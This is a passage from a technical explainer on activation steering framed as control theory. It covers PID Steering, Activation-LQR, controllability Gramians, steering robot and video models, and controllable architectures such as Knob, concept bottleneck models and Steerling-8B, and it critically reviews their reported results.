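None of these gains holds the reading at 3. The control would have to add 0.3 at every layer to replace the tenth that the layer loses, but at a reading of 3 the error is zero, so the push is zero too. The reading can balance only at a lower value, where the error is large enough for the push to make up for the loss. A higher gain brings this balance point closer to the target but makes each correction larger. With K = 1.9, the balance point is 2.85, and each correction moves the reading to the same distance on the other side of it, so the reading alternates between 0 and 5.7 indefinitely.

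*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common steering methods are proportional controllers. It treats the difference of means at layer k, written r(k), as the average error, because it measures how far activations on prompts without the behaviour are, on average, from activations on prompts with it. Adding αr(k) is then proportional control with a gain of α. The paper also puts removal by projection in this class, along with Mean-AcT, which steers the layers in order and recomputes the difference at each layer after steering the earlier ones.

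They also prove that a steady disturbance causes a lasting average error proportional to its size. A disturbance is any part of the change from layer to layer that depends on neither the error nor the push. In the example, it is the 0.3 that a layer subtracts from a reading of 3. In a language model, it comes partly from differences between prompts, which a description of the average prompt leaves out.

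### Integral and derivative terms

Engineers usually deal with a lasting error by adding a memory of past errors. A PID controller has a proportional term, an integral term that sums the past errors, and a derivative term that responds to the latest change in the error. PID Steering, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, builds the vector for each layer from all three:

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i Σ r(j) + K_d (r(k) − r(k−1))

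The sum runs over all earlier layers. In the example, with K_p = 0.5 and K_i = 0.2, the reading climbs from 0 to 1.5 and then 2.7, overshoots to 3.90 at the fifth layer, and settles at 3. It can't settle anywhere else, because any remaining error would keep changing the sum and therefore the push. Once the reading settles at 3, the sum is 1.5, and 0.2 × 1.5 supplies the 0.3 needed at each layer.

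The overshoot also comes from the sum, which keeps pushing upwards until errors of the opposite sign cancel it. The derivative term opposes fast movement. When the error drops from 3 to 1.5 at the first layer, a derivative gain of 0.2 takes 0.3 off the next push. In this example, the term lowers the peak only slightly, from 3.90 to 3.85.

Nguyen and colleagues prove corresponding results for the average error in a network, provided the gains are small enough to keep the loop stable. The integral term cancels only the part of the disturbance that a push can reach through the layer. They also measured how much of the initial error remained at each layer in a random 150-layer network and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. With the proportional term alone, the remaining error levelled off at a nonzero value. Adding the integral term brought it close to zero after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative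 term reduced the overshoot. The measure covers only the direction of the initial error, so error in other directions could remain.

To test the effect on text, they had two models continue 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for measuring toxicity. They ran the test ten times and used a classifier to count toxic continuations.

| Method | Toxic outputs, Gemma2-2B | Toxic outputs, Llama3-8B | Perplexity on Wikipedia, Gemma2-2B | Perplexity on Wikipedia, Llama3-8B |
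|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17% | 5.80% | 13.98 | 9.06 |
| Mean-AcT, layer by layer | 0.68% ± 0.21 | 1.21% ± 0.41 | 14.92 | 9.83 |
| Mean-AcT with PID | 0.51% ± 0.21 | 0.72% ± 0.49 | 15.22 | 9.56 |

Mean-AcT alone accounts for most of the reduction, and the integral and derivative terms add no more than the reported margins. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 1.8 points on Gemma and 0.8 points on Llama compared with no steering. In the image generator FLUX.1-schnell, PID Steering at medium strengths gave pictures more of a requested style, but they matched the prompt slightly less well.

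Skifstad and colleagues, who propose a competing method, tested both versions and did not find the same advantage. Mean-AcT alone did better on Gemma-2-2B, with 0.50% toxic outputs against 0.86%. The two versions were level on Llama-3-8B, and neither reduced toxicity on Qwen-2.5-14B.

### Why PID Steering is not truly closed loop

Skifstad and colleagues also object that PID Steering computes its signals in advance and is therefore effectively open loop. They are right about vectors that the control simply adds. The errors r(k) are averages over training prompts, so every u(k) is already fixed by the time an operator uses the control.

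When prompts vary, it matters whether the control measures each run or uses pushes fixed in advance. Suppose two runs have readings that start 2 apart. With fixed pushes, the gap shrinks only because each layer keeps nine tenths of it, and after five layers it is still 1.18. If the control measures each run and corrects it with a gain of 0.5, each layer keeps four tenths of the gap, and after five layers it is 0.02.

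PID Steering is better understood as planning a fixed series of vectors while accounting for the effect of the earlier ones. It can remove a lasting error from the average training prompt but can't correct an error in the current prompt. For comparison, Skifstad and colleagues built a closed-loop version, Setpoint-PID, which measures the actual reading at every layer.

### Deriving Activation-LQR

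A PID controller reacts to errors without using any information about the layers ahead, but a designer with access to the weights can calculate what those layers will do. In the network of two numbers, the run from (1, 2) ends with a formality reading of 1.49. If the operator wants 2.5 and can push only at z2, the final reading has to rise by 1.01. The last layer keeps nine tenths of a push along the formality axis, so the push at z2 needs a length of 1.01/0.9 = 1.122.

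A shorter push is possible. A general push (a, b) at z2 raises the final reading by 0.9a + 0.2b, and the shortest one for a given rise points along (0.9, 0.2). Its length is

1.01/√(0.9² + 0.2²) = 1.096

The push is (1.069, 0.238), which is only about 2% shorter than a push along the formality axis with the same effect. The difference grows with the number of layers still to come. Ten layers before the end, the best direction is roughly (0.35, 0.48), with more of the push going into the unlabelled number than into formality. A push along the formality axis would have to be 1.7 times as long for the same effect.

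Activation-LQR, a method from Skifstad and colleagues, makes this kind of calculation for every layer of a real model. LQR stands for linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool in control engineering since the 1960s.

The designer begins by replacing each layer with a linear approximation. The Jacobian A_k of layer k is the matrix that converts a small change in the layer's input into the resulting change in its output. If δz(k) is the deviation of the activation from its target, then

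δz(k+1) ≈ A_k δz(k) + u(k)

Skifstad and colleagues compute each Jacobian once, at the average activation of prompts that show the wanted behaviour.

The next step weighs error against effort. The designer chooses matrices Q, which set the cost of a deviation, and R, which set the cost of a push, and looks for the pushes with the lowest total cost:

J = δz(T)ᵀ Q_T δz(T) + Σ (δz(k)ᵀ Q_k δz(k) + u(k)ᵀ R_k u(k))

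T is the last layer. Raising Q makes the control more forceful, and raising R makes it gentler.

The right push at one layer depends on what the later layers will do with the error that remains, so the designer solves for the pushes backwards. With a single reading, let a be the share of the error that a layer keeps, and let S be the cost that one unit of squared error will cause from the next layer onwards. A push u then costs

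Ru² + S(aδ + u)²

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −Kδ, with the gain

K = aS/(R + S)

Putting this push back into the cost gives the value of S for the layer before:

S_before = Q + a²RS/(R + S)

The calculation starts at the end, where S equals the final Q, and repeats until it reaches the first layer. For a = 0.9 and Q = R = 1, the last gain is 0.45, the one before it is 0.53 and the one before that is 0.54. Earlier gains are higher because an error that the control leaves alone adds to the cost at every layer that follows. For whole activations, the same steps give matrices:

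K_k = (S_{k+1} + R_k)⁻¹ S_{k+1} A_k

S_k = Q_k + A_kᵀ (S_{k+1} − S_{k+1}(S_{k+1} + R_k)⁻¹ S_{k+1}) A_k

It remains to define the deviation. The operator cares about one reading, so the deviation is the gap in that reading, laid along the concept's direction: δz = −(β* − v·z)v. Substituting this into u = −Kδz gives the control:

u = (β* − v·z)Kv

This is the setpoint rule, except that the push goes along Kv. The reading still comes from v, the direction of the concept that the operator named. In the network of two numbers, Kv at z2 points along (0.9, 0.2) if the cost includes only the push and the final formality reading. Skifstad and colleagues tuned their control with a final cost that weights deviations in all directions equally. With that kind of cost, the push in the network of two numbers tilts less towards the second number.

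K and v are fixed before the run, so Kv is a fixed vector for each layer. The feedback comes from the factor β* − v·z, which the control recomputes at every layer for each new token.

### How similar the Jacobians are

Layers are not linear, so a layer's Jacobian changes with the input. Computing new Jacobians for every token would take far too long, so Activation-LQR uses the same gains for all tokens. This works only if the Jacobians for different inputs are similar.

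Skifstad and colleagues computed Jacobians for 50 inputs at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them in pairs. Their similarity score covers only the few directions in which each Jacobian produces its largest outputs. It is 1 if those directions and their relative sizes match, and 0 if the directions have nothing in common. For unrelated inputs, the score reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers and was lower in between. For prompts that were all about clouds, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. Other models showed a similar pattern.

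This reasonably supports reusing the gains at either end of the network, but the support is weaker for the middle layers, where many steering controls act. The score also compares only the directions in which changes leave a layer. The best push also depends on the directions the layer is most sensitive to, and these could vary more.

The researchers also derive a limit on how far the steered activations can drift from the plan. The part of a layer's response that the Jacobian misses can grow with the square of the deviation. The drift stays small if the controlled layers shrink deviations faster than these new errors add to them. In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the drift stayed below the limit at every layer. But the researchers estimated the formula's constants from sampled runs, so the limit isn't guaranteed to hold for every prompt. The limit became looser when they tracked activations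 from computer code on Japanese input, though the drift remained stable.

### Results and costs

Skifstad and colleagues tested Activation-LQR on toxicity, again using RealToxicityPrompts, and on truthfulness, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The truthfulness score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so noncommittal answers don't score well. Each cell gives the value without steering, then with it.

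| Model | Toxic outputs (%) | Perplexity, toxicity test | Truthfulness score | MMLU, truthfulness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 → 0.18 | 8.95 → 12.26 | 48.6 → 67.8 | 51.9 → 48.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40 → 0.12 | 8.96 → 22.35 | 41.6 → 60.6 | 67.8 → 65.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 → 0.12 | 6.74 → 8.35 | 46.2 → 63.6 | 64.7 → 65.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 → 0.12 | 8.30 → 9.01 | 53.2 → 76.3 | 78.8 → 71.7 |
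| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 → 0.22 | 8.61 → 8.83 | 55.3 → 84.7 | 82.8 → 75.4 |

Toxicity fell by a factor of 17 to 43, and on most models no other method in the comparison matched this. Perplexity hardly changed on the largest model but more than doubled on Qwen-2.5-3B, and the researchers could not explain the increase. Steering towards truthfulness lowered the two largest models' MMLU scores by about seven points, a large loss for a control that should make answers more accurate. The truthfulness vectors came from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, so part of the gain in truthfulness may be specific to that benchmark's style of question.

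Comparing Activation-LQR with Setpoint-PID is the closest check on whether the Jacobians help, because Setpoint-PID uses the same readings and targets without them. On a harder set of very toxic prompts, Setpoint-PID removed more toxicity than Activation-LQR for λ from 0.5 to 1.5. At λ = 2, the text produced with Setpoint-PID broke down on most models, while the text produced with Activation-LQR was still fairly varied at λ = 2.5. The researchers see this as an advantage of planning ahead.

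However, the same λ evidently gives a weaker push under Activation-LQR, so it is fairer to compare runs with similar toxicity. On Llama-3-8B, Activation-LQR reduced toxic outputs to 1.3%, with 55% of word pairs in the text distinct. Setpoint-PID had about the same variety at 2.7% toxic outputs, but only 27% of pairs were distinct when it reached 0.7%. Setpoint-PID did better on Gemma-2-9B, with 1.0% toxic outputs and 63% distinct pairs, compared with 1.5% and 56% for Activation-LQR. The Jacobians therefore seem to help on some models and not on others.

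The same λ also affects some concepts more than others. In one test, the researchers steered continuations of "Once upon a time" towards football and church at once, with the same λ for both. At λ = 1, 61% of the texts involved football and 18% involved church. At λ = 2.5, the figures were 90% and 62%. The designer therefore has to calibrate λ for each concept. The target is also a position on a straight line, so the method does not help with concepts that lie along a curve.

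Steering slowed Llama-3-8B from 47 to 34 tokens per second, and the gain matrices took up 2.0 GB of memory beside the model's 9.6 GB. A designer who steers one concept could save nearly all of the 2.0 GB by storing the vector Kv for each layer instead of the matrix K. This might not make steering much faster, since Setpoint-PID was about as slow without gain matrices.

### Which changes a push can reach

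No controller can correct a reading that its pushes do not affect. Control theory measures this with the controllability Gramian. Let Φ_k be the product of the Jacobians between the push at layer k and the final activation, so that a push u(k) changes the final activation by about Φ_k u(k). The Gramian adds up the contributions of all the layers where the control can push:

W = Σ Φ_k Φ_kᵀ

If the total effort is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the pushes, then the least effort that raises the final reading along v by an amount c is

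c/√(vᵀWv)

In the network of two numbers, with one push at z2, Φ is simply A, and W is AAᵀ:

W = [[0.85, 0.16], [0.16, 0.64]]

For formality, v = (1, 0) and vᵀWv = 0.85. Raising the final reading by 1.01 therefore takes an effort of 1.01/√0.85 = 1.096, the length of the shortest push found earlier. If the control can also push at z3, this adds an identity matrix to W and raises vᵀWv to 1.85. The least effort falls to 0.74, so spreading a change over several layers takes less effort than making it all at one layer.

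The Gramian also gives the effort needed to change the final activation by exactly d, which is √(dᵀW⁻¹d). For d = (1.01, 0), which raises formality and leaves the second number unchanged, the effort is 1.122, the length of the push along the formality axis. The shorter push takes less effort only because it also changes the second number, by 0.19 at the output. In a language model, such a change could be an unmeasured off-target effect.

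If W is nearly zero in some direction, pushes will barely move the final activation that way. The full matrix is unwieldy when each activation has thousands of numbers, but a designer interested in one reading needs only vᵀWv. One backward pass, the operation that computes gradients in training, gives its terms for every layer.

A low value lets the designer spot a problem before generating and judging any text, but a high value is much weaker evidence that the steering will work. The Gramian is computed from Jacobians, so it holds only for small changes near the inputs used to compute them. It measures distances between activations, which may not match the quality of the text. It also covers only a single pass through the layers, so it misses effects over later tokens, such as a model's recovery from steering.

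### Closed-loop steering of robots

With a robot, the controller can measure the behaviour itself. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) did this in simulation with OpenVLA, a model that converts camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They searched for neurons whose output favours words such as "up" and "forward", and kept ten. Throughout the movement, a PID controller set the activation of these neurons according to the difference between the arm's actual height or speed and its target. The target height was twice the starting height.

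They trained a second controller for each task by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for both steering and finishing the task. The table gives average success on LIBERO, a benchmark of household-style tasks.

| Control | Tasks completed, steering height | Tasks completed, steering speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Activation fixed at 20 | 27.4% | 1.8% |
| PID | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | 76.1% |

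Feedback avoided the collapse in task success, but it barely steered the arm on LIBERO. In one group of tasks, the arm's average height was 1.056 metres without steering and 1.058 with PID, and its average speed went from 14.0 to 13.9 centimetres per second. Even the strong fixed activation lowered the average height in all four groups. The ten neurons apparently have little influence on height in these tasks, and no rule for setting them could change that.

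The results on BridgeData V2, a set of pick-and-place tasks, are more convincing. Babu and colleagues measured how far and for how long the arm stayed above a set height. This figure rose from 39.2 to 47.3 with PID and to 48.0 with the fixed activation. Success rose from 40% to 46% with PID but fell to 12.5% with the fixed activation. PID increased speed less than the fixed activation did, raising the average from 16.9 to 18.9 centimetres per second rather than to 25.2, but it kept success at about 46%, while the fixed activation cut it to 15%.

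### Video models and reduced dynamics

The Jacobians that Activation-LQR needs for a video model would be too large to store. Wan 2.1, an open text-to-video model, uses about 88 million numbers to represent a 41-frame clip at a single layer. One full Jacobian would take up more than 30 petabytes, or 30 million gigabytes.

Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*, get around this by working in a small part of the activation space. They ran pairs of prompts with and without some unwanted content, took the differences between the activations, and found 64 directions that contain much of the variation in those differences. They then computed the dynamics and the gains only within these directions. This makes the calculation manageable, because a computer can multiply a Jacobian by a vector without building the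 full matrix. The control measures the video activations only along the 64 directions, and it adjusts the representation of the prompt that the video layers use.

GPT-4o judged whether each video contained the unwanted content. On Wan, the share of videos that did, averaged over five categories, fell from 36.9% to 14.6%, while the best of three other methods reduced it to 26.1%. On a second model, HunyuanVideo-1.5, the share fell from 31.5% to 12.2%, although another method did better on terrorism (16% against 24%). A measure of how consistently the videos showed their subject did not get worse on either model.

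The steered videos did differ more from the originals than those from other methods. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each video with and without steering, then scored how similar the two descriptions were. The average similarity on Wan was 0.61, compared with 0.67 to 0.83 for the other methods. For gore, it was 0.41. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a video without the gore should have a different description. The score does not separate that change from unnecessary ones.

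The same reduced method also works on robot models that predict future video along with their actions. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) used it to keep robots working when the camera angle or the gripper's starting position changed, or when the images were noisy. Before steering, they reduced the activations to three numbers and tested how well a flat plane could separate normal inputs from disturbed ones. It often separated them well in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, but hardly at all in LingBot-VA. Steering then made Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT more robust but had only a weak effect on LingBot-VA.

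Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits Braun's finding that steering a language model works more reliably when examples with and without the behaviour separate cleanly.

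## Designing a network with controls built in

So far, the designer has had to find a control in a network that wasn't trained to have one. A designer who trains the network can instead give each setting a fixed place in its computation, so that at least part of the path from the setting to the output is known in advance.

### A gate with two settings

Jiang, Cui and Zeng (2026), in *Knob*, built a control of this kind into an image classifier. A shared network processes the image and passes the result to two small output branches, each of which produces a logit for every class. The "static" branch is meant to be robust and the "dynamic" branch more sensitive. A gate g, between 0 and 1, mixes them:

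final logits = g × dynamic logits + (1 − g) × static logits

The gate has a position q, which the sigmoid function converts to a value between 0 and 1, so g = σ(q). The position moves like a weight on a spring with friction:

q″ + 2ζω q′ + ω²q = ω²q*

Here q′ is the velocity and q″ is the acceleration. A small learned network computes the target q* from the image. The operator can set the damping ratio ζ and the natural frequency ω, which start at values learned in training.

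When the gate is at rest, q′ and q″ are zero and the equation reduces to q = q*. If the target doesn't move, the settings therefore affect only how the gate gets there, not where it ends up. The natural frequency ω sets the speed, so doubling it halves the time the same movement takes. The gate overshoots the target and swings back if the damping ratio is below 1, and approaches slowly without overshooting if it is above 1.

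The network computes this motion in steps, one for each input. It uses a standard approximation that Jiang and colleagues prove stable for steps of any length. Suppose a camera enters fog and the target jumps from 0 to 1. With ω = 1 and a step of 1, the gate responds as follows.

| Inputs since the jump | Position, ζ = 0.2 | Gate, ζ = 0.2 | Position, ζ = 2 | Gate, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
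| 2 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.52 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Target | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 |

With low damping (ζ = 0.2), the position reaches the target by the second input, overshoots by half, and is still oscillating at the eighth. With high damping (ζ = 2), it never overshoots but is still 12% short after eight inputs. High damping also reduces the effect of a glitch. If the target had jumped for a single frame, the position would have peaked at 0.22 with high damping and 0.70 with low damping.

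High damping delays the gate's response to a change, but if the same unclear scan stays in view, the gate settles at the same value whatever the damping ζ. The equation therefore only partly supports Jiang and colleagues, who describe high damping as conservative and suggest that a doctor could raise it for ambiguous cases.

### Keeping the state or resetting it

A gate can move gradually only if the network keeps its position and velocity from one input to the next. Jiang and colleagues call this continuous mode, and it suits video. For unrelated photographs they use reset mode, which sets position and velocity to zero before each image and takes a single step. With a step of 1, their update rule then gives

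q = q* × ω²/(2 + 2ζω + ω²/2)

For ω = 1, the position is 34% of the target with ζ = 0.2 and 15% with ζ = 2. In reset mode, a higher damping ratio therefore scales the target down further, which pulls the gate towards an even mix of the branches, rather than damping anything. An operator who had learned the setting's effect on video would have to relearn it for single images.

### Why mixing limits overconfidence

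A classifier's confidence depends on the margin, the gap between its highest logit and the next. Suppose both branches rank "cat" first and "dog" second, with margins of 6 and 2. An even mix has a margin of 4. If these were the only two classes, the branches would be 99.8% and 88% confident, and the mix 98%. The mix can never be more confident than the more confident branch, but it will be more confident than the other.

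Mixing lowers confidence more when the branches disagree. If one branch scores "cat" 4 points above "dog" and the other scores "dog" 3 points above "cat", an even mix scores "cat" only 0.5 points higher, which gives a confidence of 62%. The formal proof covers only branches that agree on the first- and second-ranked classes, but in the experiments mixing did lower confidence most on images where the branches disagreed.

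If both branches rank the same wrong class first, every mixture of them does too, so the operator can't correct the mistake by changing ζ and ω. These settings control only the gate, while the two branches and the small network that picks the target remain as opaque as any other classifier.

### Results on damaged photographs

Jiang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which adds 19 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and snow, at five levels of severity. Calibration error is the gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy. The figures are averages of three runs in reset mode.

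| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static branch alone | 71.25% | 0.1553 | 3.48 |
| Branches combined by ordinary attention | 70.45% | 0.1648 | 3.51 |
| Gate that goes straight to its target | 72.52% | 0.1617 | 3.49 |
| Gate with a simple moving average | 71.62% | 0.1488 | 3.64 |
| Gate with the full equation | 71.49% | 0.1829 | 4.41 |

The full equation had the worst calibration error of the five. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to reset mode, in which the equation cannot smooth over time. But the gate that goes straight to its target also had worse calibration than the static branch alone, so mixing did not by itself improve calibration here.

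In continuous mode, *Knob* tested the network on one photograph while the noise on it rose abruptly from the lowest severity to the highest and then fell back. The gate moved smoothly instead of jumping, and in another test it responded less to rapid changes than to slow ones. Both results match the equation. The paper did not try a range of values for ζ and ω or test the settings with users. It presents the design as exploratory and does not claim to achieve the best calibration. Nobody has yet shown that an operator who adjusts the two settings gets better decisions.

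### Concepts as a bottleneck

The settings in *Knob* have exact meanings, but the meanings concern timing and not anything in the picture. A concept bottleneck model gives the operator settings that do describe the content. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern networks. The first part of the model predicts a list of concepts that people chose beforehand, and the second part makes the final prediction from that list alone:

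image → concept values → prediction

They tested the design on knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. Users control the network by changing the value of a concept. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can set the bone spur concept to zero, and the second part of the network recomputes the severity of the arthritis.

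To simulate such corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concept values with the true ones. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. Corrections helped most when the second part had learned from true concept values. That training made predictions slightly worse without corrections, because the second part then received predicted values, which it had never seen in training. When both parts learned together, with very little weight on getting the concepts right, inserting the true values made the predictions slightly worse.

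On the X-rays, the best versions of the bottleneck had an error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the best version misclassified 19.9% of photographs and the ordinary network 17.5%. The concepts helped when the researchers pasted each species onto one type of background for training and a different one for testing. The ordinary network then misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the best bottleneck models 48.2%.

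### Information that leaks around the concepts

If replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones makes a prediction worse, the predicted values must have contained information besides the concepts. Suppose two species both have red wings, and the first part of the model gives "red wings" a value of 0.91 for one and 0.97 for the other. A person would read both values as yes, but the second part can use the difference to tell the species apart. An operator who sets the value to 1 removes this extra information along with the error. Researchers call this problem information leakage.

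*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces leakage to such graded values. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round every concept to yes or no before the second part uses it. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), leakage is weaker with yes-or-no concepts but still occurs.

Some designs add a bypass that carries information from the image to the prediction without passing through the concepts. This makes up for an incomplete list of concepts, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that accuracy can drop substantially when such a model has to predict from the concepts alone. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that a bypass can weaken control, because it may carry the same concept that the operator is trying to change.

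A low leakage score does not show that a design's concepts control its answer, either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage in four designs by how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. The original design scored 0.052 and two later ones about twice that. The fourth, ECBM, scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

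### From classifiers to language models

A classifier needs a few dozen concepts, but a language model may have to write about anything. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes a language model with a layer of concept neurons, each connected directly to the output tokens. Setting the "sport" neuron high makes the model write sports news. The neurons' accuracy at recognising concepts in a prompt was less than one percentage point below that of a version of Llama3-8B fine-tuned for that purpose.

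Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, extended the idea to more than 33,000 named concepts in Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, so it starts with a block of masked positions and fills them in over several passes instead of writing strictly from left to right.

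Just before the output layer, a concept module splits each activation h into parts:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Each named concept has a direction Kᵢ, which the model learns in training, and a value kᵢ between 0 and 1, which it computes for each token. The model also finds about three times as many unnamed concepts on its own, with directions Uⱼ. The residual ε is whatever remains. Training rewards the model for recognising the named concepts in text, for keeping the residual small, and for making the named and unnamed parts independent.

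The output layer is linear, so each concept adds a known amount to each token's logit. Suppose the concept "tenant-landlord law" adds 4 to the logit of "lease" when its value is 1. At its current value of 0.5, it adds 2. Raising the value to 1 adds another 2, which multiplies the odds of "lease" against any token whose logit the concept doesn't change by e², or about 7.4. Setting the value to 0 instead divides those odds by the same factor. The residual has to keep its old value during the edit. If the model recomputed it from h, the parts would add up to h again and the edit would have no effect.

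### Adding and suppressing concepts

Guide Labs adds a concept with the control map h + αv, rather than by raising the concept's value in the module. It scales the concept's direction to length one and adds it to the activation at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards. The direction is a parameter that the model uses, which Madsen and colleagues consider better than an estimate from examples. But the added vector still passes through ordinary transformer layers before it reaches the module, so only the last step of its path is transparent.

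They set each concept's strength by dividing a fixed target by the largest amount its direction can add to any token's logit. If a direction adds at most 0.5 and the target is 10, the strength is 20. This evens out the direct effect on the output layer, but the calculation doesn't account for how the layers in between change the effect.

Suppression combines a negative push with a correction to the logits. The correction lowers only the tokens that the concept favours, because subtracting the concept's full contribution would also raise every token to which it contributes negatively. For "academic and commercial publishing", subtracting the full contribution made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely.

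### What Guide Labs measured

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reported the company's first systematic test in February. Nguyen steered Steerling-8B towards 100 concepts on 20 prompts each, and a language model judged the replies. The average score for concept presence rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while the quality score fell from 1.633 to 1.371. The test did not compare steering with prompting.

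Madsen and colleagues included one when they tested a checkpoint from late in the model's main training. They used 72 randomly chosen concepts and scored both concept and quality from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompt with the concept's name and description | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

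Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did but produced much worse text, and prompting had the better overall score. Prompting also beat most steering methods on AxBench, so building the directions into the model did not change that ranking. About a third of the concepts did not become active in the module at any strength.

Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to the training, which had never included an added concept direction, so the model had not learned to respond to one. They added a steering phase to a later stage of training, using about 400 million tokens with a concept label on each relevant token. In this phase, they inject a concept's direction and reward the model for activating the concept in the module and for giving more probability to words that express it. The table describes the model before this phase, and it shows designers that a named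 direction in the architecture does not make a working control unless the model is also trained to respond to it.

### An outside test

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Steerling-8B on medical triage. The model read patient descriptions and had to recognise which patients needed urgent attention. In the main set of cases, written by a doctor, it detected 47 hazards and missed 85. For each case, the researchers picked the 20 concepts most closely associated with its type of hazard and set their values directly in the module.

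| Change to the concept values | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high but normal value | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The hazard concepts did no better than random ones (p = 0.84). Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% of the concept values were below 0.01 and concluded that the named concepts contribute almost nothing to the model's computation on this task.

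The result is bad for the control, but the model was also a poor subject for the test because it could barely tell hazardous cases from harmless ones. It raised the alarm in 35% of all the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones. Nguyen describes it as a base model, with no training in following instructions. In the doctor's cases, it detected 36% of the hazards. If each intervention had just replaced the answer with a random one that raised the alarm 36% of the time, the interventions would have corrected 36% of the misses and lost 64% of the detections. Interventions with random concepts came close to this, correcting 31% and losing 62%.

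The researchers also set values in the module, while Guide Labs' own tests added directions in earlier layers. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that editing the named values did not fix this model's triage, but it provides little evidence about whether a model that could do the task would respond to changes to its concepts.

### What built-in concepts cost

To measure how the concept module affects performance, Madsen and colleagues trained pairs of smaller models on the same data, with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The models with the module improved slightly faster as computing power grew, so the loss in performance did not increase with scale. The smallest models exaggerate this trend, because the fixed list of concepts took up 89% of the parameters in the ten-million-parameter model but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. The full model scored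 within roughly 10% of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models also differ in data and training method, so the paired runs are a better measure of the module's effect.

Leakage remains. Removing the residual would force every prediction through the concepts, but the model lost so much ability without the residual that Guide Labs kept it. After 1.35 trillion tokens of training, the concepts in Steerling-8B accounted for 88% of the total size of the contributions to the logits, and the residual for 12%. The 88% includes the unnamed concepts, so the share an operator can identify by name is smaller. Late in the main training, the named and unnamed parts also began to carry overlapping information. When they overlap, setting a named concept to zero may leave the same information in the unnamed part. Guide Labs responded by adding a penalty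 on overlap between the named concepts and the residual, and by dropping the residual more often during training.

Someone also has to choose the concepts before training begins. Radiologists already agreed on the ten concepts for knee X-rays, but no such list exists for language. Guide Labs used software to extract hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merge them into its list of concepts, and label more than a trillion tokens of training text. The labels fit imperfectly, and a language model that compared a sample of concept names with the words each concept most favours rated the match 3.77 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. An operator who needs a concept outside the list has to look for it among roughly 100,000 unnamed concepts, or extract a steering vector from examples as with any other model.

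## Testing whether the control does what its label says

Labelling a control "formality" implies up to three claims: turning it up makes the text more formal, doing so changes little else about the text, and the control acts on the direction the model uses to represent formality. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others.

To show that formality rises, a designer needs a response curve from prompts that were not used to build or tune the control. Consistent differences between the example pairs can suggest which vectors are worth testing, but they can't replace the test. To show that little else changes, the designer must score behaviours that the label does not mention. To show that the model itself uses the direction, the designer also needs evidence from inside the network, because different interventions can produce the same text.

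An operator who only wants more formal letters does not need to know which direction the model uses. Which direction the model uses does matter if the operator also relies on the reading along the steering direction to set a target or trigger an alarm, or if a researcher treats successful steering as proof of how the model represents formality.

### Why the output does not determine the push

In the two-number network, starting from (1, 2) gives z2 = (1.3, 1.6). Very different pushes to z2 can give the same final formality reading.

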